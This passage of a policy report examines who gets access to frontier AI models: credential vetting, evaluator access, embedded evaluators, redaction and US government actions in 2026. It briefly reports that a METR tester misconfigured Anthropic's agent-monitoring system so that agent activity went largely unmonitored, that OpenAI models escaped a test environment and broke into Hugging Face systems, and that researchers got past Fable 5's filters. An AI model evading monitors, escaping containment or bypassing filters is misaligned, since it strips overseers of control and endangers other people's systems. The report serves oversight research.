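In the example, *R* is about 555. Because offenders are so rare, refusing fewer honest people reduces the number of mistakes much more than catching a larger share of offenders. Halving *f* would let in 2,500 more honest users, while raising *d* from 90% to 95% would stop an average of 0.5 more offenders.

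The vetting can still be worthwhile, because the harms differ in size. If each honest user who loses access loses $2,000 worth of work, stopping one offender costs honest users about $1.1 million. A serious attack on a hospital or bank could easily cost more than that, and a biological attack could cost far more. It would make no sense to vet users this way for help with ordinary programming mistakes.

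The calculation also assumes that refusal prevents the attack. If nine out of ten rejected offenders could do the same damage with a free model, the harm per offender would have to exceed $11 million to justify the refusals. Free models soon catch up, which weakens the case for vetting access to any particular model. Developers should then move that model to a less demanding tier or drop the vetting requirement.

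Letting rejected applicants try again helps if mistakes are random. Anthropic allows them to reapply after seven days. In the example, one independent second attempt cuts the number of honest people excluded from 5,000 to 250, but raises the expected number of offenders admitted from 1 to 1.9. Some real mistakes are random. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* lists blurry documents, cropped photos and technical faults among the reasons its identity checks fail.

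But retrying does not help someone whom the system rejects for the same reason each time. In a forum post titled *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher at a large company reported that Anthropic had approved them instantly, while OpenAI kept refusing them even though Persona had accepted their documents. Support staff said they could not escalate the case.

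OpenAI has made at least one such mistake on a wider scale. While correcting a fault in its verification process, it removed access from a group of individual Blue users, and later apologised. It told them to apply again but did not guarantee approval. One user wrote in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026) that they had used the access for more than a month, lost it because of the fault and then failed the new check. These posts don't show how often such errors occur, and neither company's programme guide gives a refusal rate. Publishing the number of applications, refusals and successful second attempts would let outsiders estimate *f*. A human reviewer who could overturn automated results would help people who gain nothing by trying again.

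### Credentials for weights and computing power

*Beyond the Binary* proposed that credentials could also control who downloads a model's weights. Verified researchers could then study a model in ways that hosted access does not allow, but the developer could not take the weights back if it approved the wrong person. *Beyond the Binary* also warns that licence terms are hard to enforce, citing allegations that Chinese military users had adopted Meta's open-weight models despite an explicit ban.

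The risk of a leak depends on how many people are approved. Suppose each of them has a one in 10,000 chance per year of leaking the weights, whether through malice, carelessness or theft. The chance of at least one leak in a year is then about 1% with 100 people and about 63% with 10,000. After one leak, anyone who was refused access can get the model too. Credentialed downloads therefore suit a small research community but not a market of ordinary customers.

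Toh and Jain would apply tiers to all AI systems. Their first tier, for learning, allows anonymous use and open weights. The second, for research and development, requires users to be identified and their use recorded as models become more capable. The third, for frontier systems, is open only to vetted organisations and purposes. A system's tier depends on its capability, its autonomy, its intended use and the consequences of misuse in its field. If these factors point to different tiers, the highest applies. A model that can act for long periods without supervision could therefore face stricter rules than a more capable one that only answers questions. Toh and Jain would have independent evaluation bodies certify the tiers, so that developers do not set the rules for their own customers.

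This proposal classifies entire systems, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic mostly classify functions within a model. Under Toh and Jain's rule, Lantern's hacking ability could put the whole system in the third tier, and a volunteer maintaining a small program could then not use it even to tidy code. With separate permissions for each function, the volunteer could tidy code freely and would need to apply only for help with attacks. But function-level tiers depend on filters that can tell these uses apart, and those filters make mistakes.

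An older proposal would check the people who rent computing power. Under the scheme Egan and Heim set out in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), cloud companies would have to identify customers who rent enough chips to train an advanced model, as banks must identify theirs. The companies would also keep records and report to the government. This moves the check from the finished model to the training run, where there are far fewer people to vet. But it does not cover developers with their own chips, and as training gets cheaper it would have to include more and more ordinary customers.

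### Privacy and people without an institution

Credential schemes collect sensitive information. An individual applying to Anthropic needs a physical identity document and may have to take a live selfie, and the company retains records of their security work. Anyone who stole those records could learn of unrepaired flaws in the applicant's systems. Researchers may also have legitimate reasons to stay anonymous. Someone who finds a flaw in a government's surveillance software, for example, may not want a company to hold their name alongside the evidence.

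Developers can reduce these risks by deleting identity documents soon after the check and storing names separately from requests. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store the retained data on systems they control, which would help companies with their own cloud infrastructure more than individuals. Vetting cannot fully protect against shared or stolen accounts, so developers also need secure sign-in and monitoring for unusual use.

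People without an employer or a recognised institution can get only limited access. Anthropic and OpenAI each admit independent researchers to a security tier, and Anthropic explicitly includes open-source maintainers and people who look for flaws in return for rewards. But neither company takes individual applications for its higher tiers, so a talented student could pass every reasonable test of skill and intent and still have no organisation through which to apply. OpenAI's programme is also unavailable in some regions.

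Anthropic offers some of these people the results of a restricted model without direct access to it. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes how customers on Anthropic's business plans can have Mythos 5 scan their code and suggest patches, but cannot tell it to write an attack. Anthropic is also working with security companies to build the model into their products. It has set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure open-source software, so a maintainer could receive a patch from one of those organisations without proving anything to Anthropic.

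A code-scanning service needs less vetting because the user controls less of what the model does. The dual-use problem remains, since a list of flaws in a widely used program is valuable to an attacker even without working attack code. To scan only customers' own code, the service would need to verify ownership, which is difficult for open-source code that anyone can copy.

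## Access for academic researchers and outside testers

The bank's engineer uses Lantern to find flaws in software, while university scientists and specialist testing organisations look for flaws in Lantern itself. They study how often it misses a software flaw, whether its misuse filters hold, and what it does while only its makers are using it. They often need more access than a customer gets, even a customer with a credential.

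### What a customer account leaves out

Some researchers need the model without its misuse filters. When the filters flag a request to Fable 5, an older model answers it, so a scientist who measured Fable 5's knowledge of viruses through an ordinary account would partly be measuring the older model. Researchers also need a version that stays the same. If the developer updates or retires a hosted model halfway through an eight-week experiment, nobody can properly finish the experiment or repeat it.

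Other questions require access to the model's internals. A researcher who suspects that a model recognises tests and behaves better during them may need its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while working on a request) or its weights. Internal company data can matter as much. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks through a programming interface, but could not set an upper limit on the model's ability from the results. A little extra evidence from Anthropic supported METR's view that the model was roughly in line with earlier progress.

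Testing a finished model also comes too late for some dangers. Apollo Research, which checks models for covert disobedience, points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that a model could do serious harm inside the company developing it long before its release. The likelihood depends partly on that company's monitoring, which outsiders cannot examine through an interface.

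In a 2022 paper, *Structured Access*, Toby Shevlane proposed an alternative to publishing a model or keeping it secret. The developer lets outsiders use the model within limits that they cannot escape by altering or reconstructing it. Hosted access works this way for customers. The same arrangement could let researchers inspect or fine-tune a model without taking away a copy.

Developers have not settled how much access to give outside testers. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a RUSI paper (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), divides access into three levels. With black-box access, a tester can only send requests and read the answers. Grey-box access adds some internal information or the ability to fine-tune the model. White-box access includes the weights, training data and development records. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose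 AI commits its signatories to give outside evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", but does not define "sufficient".

### Awarded but not authorised

Developers and public bodies now offer scientists free accounts, credits and computing time, which slightly narrow the universities' computing gap. Anthropic alone has announced 10,000 free or discounted seats for scientific research groups. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examines whether recipients can use such awards for the work they planned.

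Lavinda, a chemist, reviewed 15 programmes, using public pages saved on 19 September 2026. Ten qualified because they offered frontier models or AI computing, named academic or nonprofit researchers as recipients, published their terms and still took applications. OpenAI and Anthropic ran six of these, an American public agency ran one, and universities or a consortium ran the other three. Of the five excluded, two were general cloud-credit schemes whose pages did not mention AI, and three no longer took applications.

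Lavinda recorded ten features of each programme, including who may apply, how long access lasts and who is liable. Lavinda tried the coding rules on three programmes and revised them once before finalising them. Two AI-assisted passes then applied the rules to the saved pages, each without access to the other's answers.

| Public terms of the ten programmes | First pass | Second pass |
|---|---|---|
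| State at least one condition of eligibility | 9 | 9 |
| Admit only certain types of institution | 5 | 5 |
| Do not say how long access lasts | 6 | 6 |
| Report no measure of use or results | 7 | 7 |
| Do not say who is liable | 5 | 7 |
| Do not establish a direct path from award to use | 8 | 9 |

Lavinda counted only three hidden admission requirements across all ten programmes in each pass, having expected many. The terms were much vaguer about what happens after an award. A researcher may receive access without having the institution's permission to use it for the intended research, which Lavinda calls the "authorization gap". The gap may involve a delay, a further approval, or the lack of anyone who can decide.

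The figures in the last row are weaker than they look because they combine confirmed, possible and unclear cases. Only one of the two passes found a confirmed obstacle, and only in one programme. The passes agreed on how to classify just five of the ten programmes in this row. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect, was 0.275, compared with 1 for the rows on institution type and duration. The table is good evidence that programmes leave details unstated, but it does not show how many researchers are held up by obstacles.

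The paper describes how Lavinda got stuck at an unnamed American university. Lavinda had been awarded a workspace with 25 seats and wanted to share it with supervised students, who would use only public or unrestricted scientific information. University policy told staff to contact the IT department before acquiring any AI product, even a free one, so Lavinda asked whether the plan complied and what approval it needed. The system issued an automatic ticket, but 18 days later nobody had given a substantive answer, and the university still had not replied when the paper came out.

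One case, reported by the person it happened to, shows that the gap can occur but not how common it is. The mechanism is plausible, though, because a university with a procurement office, a security team and an existing contract can approve an award routinely, while a researcher elsewhere may have to work out the procedure as the time to use the award runs out. Credential schemes have this drawback because they rely on institutions to supervise their staff.

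Lavinda suggests that programmes publish how many awards lead to use, how long that takes, whether the recipient's institution has cleared the work, and whether the project is still running after a set period, such as 90 days. Programmes should also name who is responsible for added users and restricted data. Universities could help by naming who decides and setting a deadline for the decision.

### What a tester could steal or leak

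Developers have their own reasons to hesitate, because an outsider with deep access could copy, alter or expose the model. Hurel and colleagues tried to make these worries specific. They held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and consulted 39 experts in all from developers, testing organisations, government and civil society. Participants and other specialists reviewed drafts. Google supported the project. The resulting Access–Risk Matrix covers closed models and private testers, but not government regulators or open-weight models.

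The matrix compares eight kinds of access with eight kinds of risk. A rating is high if the access is a main route to the harm and the harm would be much harder to cause without it. It is medium if the access helps substantially and low if it contributes only indirectly. Four of the eight kinds of access appear below, with a dash where the matrix gives no rating.

| Risk | Sending requests | Reading internals | Changing internals | Computing infrastructure |
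|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Medium | High | Medium | Medium |
| Reconstructing its capabilities | Low | Medium | – | Low |
| Manipulating the model | – | – | High | Medium |
| Bypassing safeguards | High | Medium | High | Low |
| Use for real-world harm | Medium | Medium | High | Medium |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium | Medium |
| Stolen credentials | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
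| Access that outlasts permission | Medium | – | High | High |

Suppose Lantern's developer gives a university team an account on the servers that run the model. The two high ratings in the infrastructure column concern the account itself, because a thief would value its credentials and the developer may struggle to notice or remove access that has continued too long. The medium ratings cover the risks that an intruder might infer secrets from the hardware's behaviour, tamper with the software that delivers answers, or hijack the chips to run harmful requests, and that a badly configured server could expose part of the system. The rating for helping a rival rebuild Lantern is low because details of the hardware would help only a little. The rating for bypassing safeguards is also low, although a flaw in the infrastructure could let someone get around controls in the application.

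Hurel and colleagues recommend hardware security keys, the narrowest permissions the work allows, credentials that expire automatically, and a security check on the testers before they start. These ordinary precautions address both high ratings without shutting out the university team.

The ratings describe how much an attack depends on a kind of access. They don't measure how likely the attack is or how much damage it would do, so a developer can't decide whether to admit someone by adding up a column. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative, and most of their real examples don't involve third-party testing. The closest to it is LLaMA, which Meta gave to approved researchers in February 2023 and which then appeared in full on a file-sharing network.

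### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works for an outside organisation but has much the same access to a developer's systems, staff and documents as an employee, usually while working in the developer's offices. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that this can be safer for the developer than equally deep remote access, because testers can use company laptops in a secure room and need not send credentials over the internet.

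Access to a developer's internal systems can reveal faults that remote testers would miss. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents. Changing one setting made the system misclassify an agent's activity, so that the activity was much less likely to be monitored. METR said the flaw was "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

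A later visit to OpenAI was more constrained. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days there investigating how OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. They could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

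In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Amodei also called on governments to require this of other frontier companies.

On 18 September, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Anthropic and the consulting firm each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access, which also fits the company's pledge on outside evaluation under the White House Accord. SecureBio is another evaluator, and Anthropic has begun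 talks with Hugging Face.

The METR team's six members have Anthropic equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require them to redact some sensitive findings.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise on 12 September, and on 16 November the company signed agreements with four assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one of these agreements, under which six people will work inside OpenAI for four months with access limited by agreed rules. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement provides less than the employee-level access Altman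 promised.

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The two are alike mainly in that they work inside the organisation they examine. A bank cannot choose or dismiss its government examiners, and although American national banks pay for their supervision, the regulator sets the fee. The regulator can also order a bank to change, while METR cannot order Anthropic to do anything. METR can, however, publish its findings, which bank examiners usually keep confidential. Legal powers do not guarantee success. The Federal Reserve concluded in 2023 that its supervisors had seen weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank but had not made the bank fix them in time.

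### When the firm picks its examiner

A developer that chooses its own evaluator can look for a lenient one. Suppose five evaluators can test a model, and each has an independent 20% chance of missing a serious fault. If someone else assigns one of them, the fault goes unnoticed 20% of the time. If the developer can try all five privately and publish only the most favourable report, the chance that at least one misses the fault is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. Charnock and colleagues mention exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw before an evaluator publishes. Such clauses might persuade a nervous developer to take part, but they would also let it shop for a lenient evaluator in this way.

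Payment creates a more familiar conflict of interest. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that frontier companies neither own nor govern their evaluators, and that evaluators refuse any reward that depends on their findings. It also asks that evaluators have no other significant business with the companies they examine. That condition could be difficult for Accenture to meet, because it earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI. Anthropic acknowledges that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation.

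METR took no payment for its autumn assessment of Anthropic but accepted free use of the models for the work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). An unpaid evaluator still depends on the company for future access. It may soften a criticism to keep that access, and outsiders would find this hard to detect.

So far METR has been willing to disagree in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR had seen a private version of the company's report, which Brinsa (2026) compares with the public one in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding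 up its research significantly but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two, thought that figure more likely too high than too low, and still considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. Readers learned how close the estimate was only because an outsider had read both versions.

Redaction is the harder problem. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks and held some 15 interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised them. The report discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk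 Report (February to March 2026)*, based on the best internal models of four companies, had noted no important redactions beyond those marked in the text.

Anthropic said the November redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, since a detailed account of how a leading company speeds up its research would help rivals do the same. Evaluators on site may also overhear things unrelated to their task. Companies face legal risks too, and Charnock and colleagues cite a court that ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. If assessment stays voluntary, only the companies that admit evaluators take on these risks.

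But confidentiality also prevents readers from checking whether the evidence supports the conclusion, so they have to trust METR. METR has the right to say that redactions occurred and to list the kinds of evidence affected, which only partly solves the problem.

Charnock and colleagues would give developers a narrow right to redact sensitive details, but would not let them redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Evaluators would keep editorial control, state whether a redaction affects their conclusions, and publish at least every quarter. They would take serious unresolved concerns to the company's board and, if other mechanisms failed, to a government body. A cooling-off period could protect secrets by preventing evaluators from going straight to work for a competitor. Senior American bank examiners face a similar one-year restriction on paid work for banks they have supervised.

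These rules would not stop a company from choosing a lenient examiner. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has proposed a legal framework in which large developers must hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them, under a system that rates evaluators and assigns them to companies. This would address the problem directly, but the system would need enough qualified people, and few organisations can do this work today. Letting a second team see the same unredacted evidence would also help, because readers could compare two judgements even if they could not see the evidence.

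### Testers without an invitation

Most people who find a fault in a model have no agreement with the company that made it. To learn whether Lantern's filters can fail, a researcher has to send requests that its makers forbid. The company may close the researcher's account, and fear of a lawsuit may stop the research from starting. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbor" in which companies would promise not to take legal action against good-faith safety research or suspend accounts for it.

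The contract clauses that Hurel and colleagues recommend include liability waivers and safe-harbour terms for good-faith research, and a duty to report dangerous dual-use capabilities to the developer within a fixed number of hours. But a contract protects only testers whom the company has already accepted, while a public policy covering anyone who met its conditions would also protect a student or an independent critic.

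A company's promise not to take legal action against testers needs conditions, because an attacker could also claim to be doing research. The company could require testers to report what they find promptly, leave other people's data and systems alone, and withhold working attacks from publication until it has had time to respond. It could check afterwards whether testers had complied, without judging their motives in advance. The promise would not bind a prosecutor, or a third party whose systems the test had damaged, so full protection would need legislation.

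Safe harbour would also make testers more independent, because they would not need an invitation that the company could withdraw. But uninvited testers normally get only black-box access, so they could expose a broken filter on Lantern but not a gap in how its makers monitor their internal agents.

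## Government review before release: the United States in 2026

An evaluator such as METR can publish what it finds inside a laboratory but cannot make the laboratory delay a release. A government that reviews a model before release may have up to three separate powers: to look at the model, to delay its release, and to choose who uses it first.

Suppose officials test the Lantern model for two weeks while its developers are still finishing their own checks. Their review does not delay the release. If the officials ask for another month, they delay it for everyone. If they then remove a foreign bank from the list of first users, they are also deciding who gets early access, and the bank may never learn why it was removed.

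Between May and December 2026 the US administration took up all three powers, by means that differed greatly in legal force.

| Date (2026) | Event | Power over the model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 May | Testing agreements with three more developers | To look, by consent |
| 2 June | Executive Order 14409 | To look first and help choose early users, by consent |
| 12 June | Commerce Department order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | To exclude foreign nationals, by compulsion |
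| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the order | None over these models |
| 4 August | Companies review the finished framework | Unpublished |
| 29 September | White House Accord | None; companies hire their own auditors |
| 3 December | Deadlines under the accord | None |

### Testing by agreement

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models that developers agree to share with it. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed the first such agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. On 5 May 2026 the department announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first. According to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White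 House*, the companies share early versions of their models so that CAISI can assess the models' capabilities and security before release.

CAISI has a clear advantage over a private evaluator because it does not depend on the developer for money. But it is part of the Commerce Department, which also issues export controls, so a company that shows CAISI a fault in its model is showing it to the department that can take the model off the market. The department used that power against Anthropic in June, though not because of CAISI's tests. A company that expects to be punished for candour will show the testers less. For this reason, some regulators of other dangerous industries keep fault reporting separate from enforcement. In American aviation, for instance, NASA runs a confidential near-miss reporting scheme on the regulator's behalf.

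### The order of 2 June

President Trump planned to sign an order on frontier models on 21 May with technology executives present. According to Fortune (2026), he cancelled the event because he disliked the draft and did not want to endanger America's lead over China. He signed a revised version on 2 June without ceremony. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, calls the revision a minor win for the industry. The revision cut the government's preview from 90 days to 30, though some companies had hoped for 14.

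Executive Order 14409 gave officials 60 days to set up the scheme. A developer can ask whether a model, even one still in development, counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using the classified hacking test, after consulting other officials. The developer can then offer the 30-day preview and work with the government to select the trusted partners who get the model next. The White House text requires the government to protect the developer's secrets during the preview.

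The threshold covers only hacking ability. A model that could guide someone through making a biological virus but was mediocre at hacking would not meet it, though CAISI might still test such a model under its own agreements. The order also sets no standard that a model must pass, so officials who found something alarming in Lantern could only warn its makers and prepare government systems.

The 30 days come before the partners' stage, not immediately before the public release. If Lantern's makers gave officials 30 days and partners another 60, the public would wait 90 days, and the order doesn't limit how long the partners' stage can last. The effect of the government preview depends on how soon a rival catches up. Suppose a rival will match Lantern 90 days after Lantern is ready. Suppose also that Lantern finds 1,000 flaws and that, as in the earlier example, partners fix half of the remaining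 flaws in their 70% of the software every 60 days. Each day of government preview then leaves partners one less day to fix flaws before the rival catches up.

| Government preview | Days left for partners | Flaws fixed when the rival arrives | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 450 | 550 |
| 14 days, as some companies wanted | 76 | 410 | 590 |
| 30 days, as in the order | 60 | 350 | 650 |
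| 90 days, as in the draft | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

On these assumptions, the industry had a reasonable security argument against the 90-day draft, as well as a commercial one. A month's delay is a much smaller loss, and may be none if officials use the time well. The order creates a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and distribute patches. If the clearinghouse sent Lantern's findings to software makers from the first day, repairs could begin before any partner had the model. The table describes what happens if officials keep the findings to themselves, as an intelligence agency might want to do with a flaw it could use.

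The order also directs the Department of Homeland Security to make security tools, including covered models "where appropriate", easier to get for state and local authorities and for operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. These are among the groups that staged release leaves out, since a company choosing its own partners for their reach has less reason to start with them.

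### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, it received a directive to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States", including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

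Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone that evening because it had no means of telling foreign users from Americans, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic 'abruptly disables' Fable 5 and Mythos 5 following US government order*. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that officials had not ordered a general shutdown. An Associated Press report, carried by Broadband Breakfast as *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026), called the controls the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced models.

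The directive came after Amazon researchers used Fable 5 to obtain information about carrying out a cyberattack. Anthropic said the government was worried about a possible way around the filters that limit Fable 5's use for tasks such as finding software flaws. The company called the problem narrow and complained that it had received no detailed written support for the government's position, according to a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

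On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected organisations (Engadget, *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*, 2026). On 30 June Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, wrote to the company that a licence was "no longer required" to export Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July.

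Lutnick's wording matters for the argument about licensing because the White House had declared, ten days before the directive, that its order authorised no mandatory licensing of new models. That disclaimer applies only to the order's own section on frontier models. The Commerce Department used a separate power, export law, to require a licence for two named Anthropic products, three days after one of them had gone on public sale. The government therefore did not need the June order to license a model, and the disclaimer did not protect Anthropic. Anthropic also could not have avoided the licence requirement by joining the voluntary framework, because officials had not yet written it.

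Some routine requests to the restored Fable 5, including coding and debugging, now go to the older Opus 4.8, according to RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm. Lutnick said the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, Bove (2026) reported in Fortune. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that stricter filters were one condition of restoring the model. If so, officials influenced what the product would do for paying customers, as well as sight of the model, the timing of its release and who could use it.

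### Was the danger real?

The government had a serious case for acting. Only filters separated the public Fable 5 from the restricted Mythos 5. If someone had found a reliable way past them, anyone with an account might have had much of the restricted model's hacking ability. An attacker needs only a few days with such a tool to find flaws in a hospital's or power company's systems. The developer loses sales while a model is offline, but most of the harm from an attack falls on other people, so it has some reason to judge its own filters generously. Officials may also have intelligence they can't make public about which foreign groups are looking for such tools.

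Acting quickly also has value when the evidence is unclear. Officials can lift a suspension, as they did, but cannot undo an attack.

Anthropic replied that any sufficiently capable model, including Opus 4.8 and models from other companies, could have found the same vulnerability and written an attack for it. This is a strong objection if true, because the directive left Opus 4.8 on sale throughout. Foreign nationals would have lost the newest model but kept one that could do what the government feared. The reply is incomplete, though, because two models may both be able to find one flaw while one does it cheaply and reliably across thousands of programs and the other needs an expert to guide it. The Lantern example and Anthropic's own reason for restricting Mythos Preview both depend on that difference.

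A fair test would give both models the same programs and the same way around the filters, then count how many working attacks each produces per thousand dollars. If Fable 5 did no better than Opus 4.8, the directive protected nobody. Without written reasons or a published comparison, outsiders can conclude only that officials had grounds to investigate, and cannot tell whether those grounds justified 18 days of suspension for every customer.

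The directive also hindered defensive security work. Defenders lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks, until its partial return on 26 June. They could still repair known flaws, but could not use Mythos 5 to look for more.

### Nationality as a credential

The June directive was a form of credentialed access with a single criterion. It applied to people inside the United States through the "deemed export" rule, under which showing controlled technology to a foreigner counts as exporting it to that person's country. The rule dates from a time when the technology was usually a blueprint or a manufacturing process, and the people who might see it were laboratory employees whose papers the employer had already checked. A hosted model may have millions of users, and its developer knows their email addresses and payment cards, neither of which establishes citizenship.

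For ordinary deemed exports, American rules do not count permanent residents as foreign. The phrase Anthropic quoted, "any foreign national", has no such exception. Read literally, it would exclude an engineer who had lived in the United States for thirty years on a green card.

Checking nationality works best against foreign users who give their real names and have no American to help them. A foreign intelligence service can rent an American front company, buy a stolen account or recruit a citizen, and a foreign criminal can buy a stolen account for a few dollars. The nationality rule has no effect on American criminals. It does make ordinary misuse from abroad somewhat harder, and an investigator who finds a foreign user behind a borrowed American account has evidence of deliberate evasion.

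A nationality rule is certain to stop only honest users, because attackers can borrow accounts. Suppose Lantern has 100,000 users, of whom 60,000 are foreign nationals, and ten users plan an attack. If foreigners are no more likely than Americans to be among the ten, the rule removes six attackers and 59,994 honest users, or about 10,000 for each attacker. Excluding 60,000 users at random would work as well. Even if all ten attackers were foreign and none had a borrowed account, the rule would exclude about 6,000 honest users for each attacker, compared with about 555 under the vetting in the earlier credential example.

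A defender of the rule can answer that it targets foreign states, and that one successful theft or attack by a state could do more damage than thousands of ordinary crimes. But states are also best able to get around it. The rule makes more sense for work with a model's weights or design, where a single foreign agent on the staff could take everything, than for sending questions to a hosted model. Even for work on the model itself, the rule would have barred many of the people who built Fable 5, some of whom may have been best placed to repair the filter.

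The accidental exclusions reach well beyond one company. Project Glasswing's partners come from many countries. Open-source maintainers live around the world, and when one in Germany or India fixes a program, American users get the fix too. An expert quoted in Cyber Daily's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) expected the decision to "reverberate" across the Asia-Pacific region. A foreign hospital or ministry that has seen an American model become unavailable overnight has a reason to keep a downloadable Chinese model in reserve, because no American official can switch it off.

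Greenberg Traurig advised developers and their customers to consider whether they now need controls that establish users' nationality. A developer would have to ask every user, including Americans, for a passport or similar document, because a user who provides none could be American or foreign. About half of Americans have no passport. Developers would also have to keep the records long enough to prove compliance, and storing identity documents creates privacy risks.

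The government may have restricted access by nationality because the available law provided that criterion, not because anyone thought it the best test of danger. Export controls let the government act against foreign access at once, without a new statute. Anthropic could not apply the rule, so it withdrew the product from all users. If officials wanted every user cut off while the company repaired a filter, they got that result by chance. A developer with good nationality records would have kept serving Americans, leaving the same filter weakness open to 340 million people.

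### Who gets the model first

The exclusion by nationality lasted 18 days, but government approval of early customers has lasted longer. OpenAI first released its next general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers the government had approved, and objected to having to do so. In July CNBC reported that the administration was deciding who could have access to new models, but an official denied this.

The two accounts may be less opposed than they sound. Under the June order, developers "collaborate" with the government to select trusted partners. If a company proposes 50 names and officials object to five, either side could be said to have chosen the customers. Whether officials are giving advice or have a veto depends on whether the company can, and dares to, admit those five anyway.

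It makes sense to consult the government about such a list, because officials know which software runs the electricity grid and which contractor had spies in its network last year, and a company's own list may favour its largest customers. But OpenAI had argued in April that no central authority should decide who gets to defend themselves, and that argument applies to the government as much as to a company. In one respect it applies more strongly, because a customer refused by one company can try a competitor, whereas a government veto could bind every American developer.

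Officials finished the framework in early August (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). On 4 August the White House showed it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and others, and the companies at the meeting agreed to it. The administration had no plans to publish it, and only a select group of companies would know the details (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). The undisclosed details included the models covered, the thresholds and the names of the trusted partners (Fortune, 2026). Smaller laboratories were unhappy.

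On 9 September a coalition of policy groups asked the president to release the framework. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) praised the administration's aims but said that a federal process for reviewing frontier models must be public.

Some secrecy is justified, because a developer that knew the exact test could train a model to score just under the threshold, and attackers could use a full list of partners to choose whose accounts to steal. But officials could publish the kinds of skill they measure, the criteria for becoming a partner, and the number of organisations accepted and refused, without revealing the test questions or the partners' names. At present, a hospital supplier left off the list for Lantern could not find out whether it had failed a criterion, annoyed someone or never been considered. It also could not appeal, because the June order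 creates no enforceable right.

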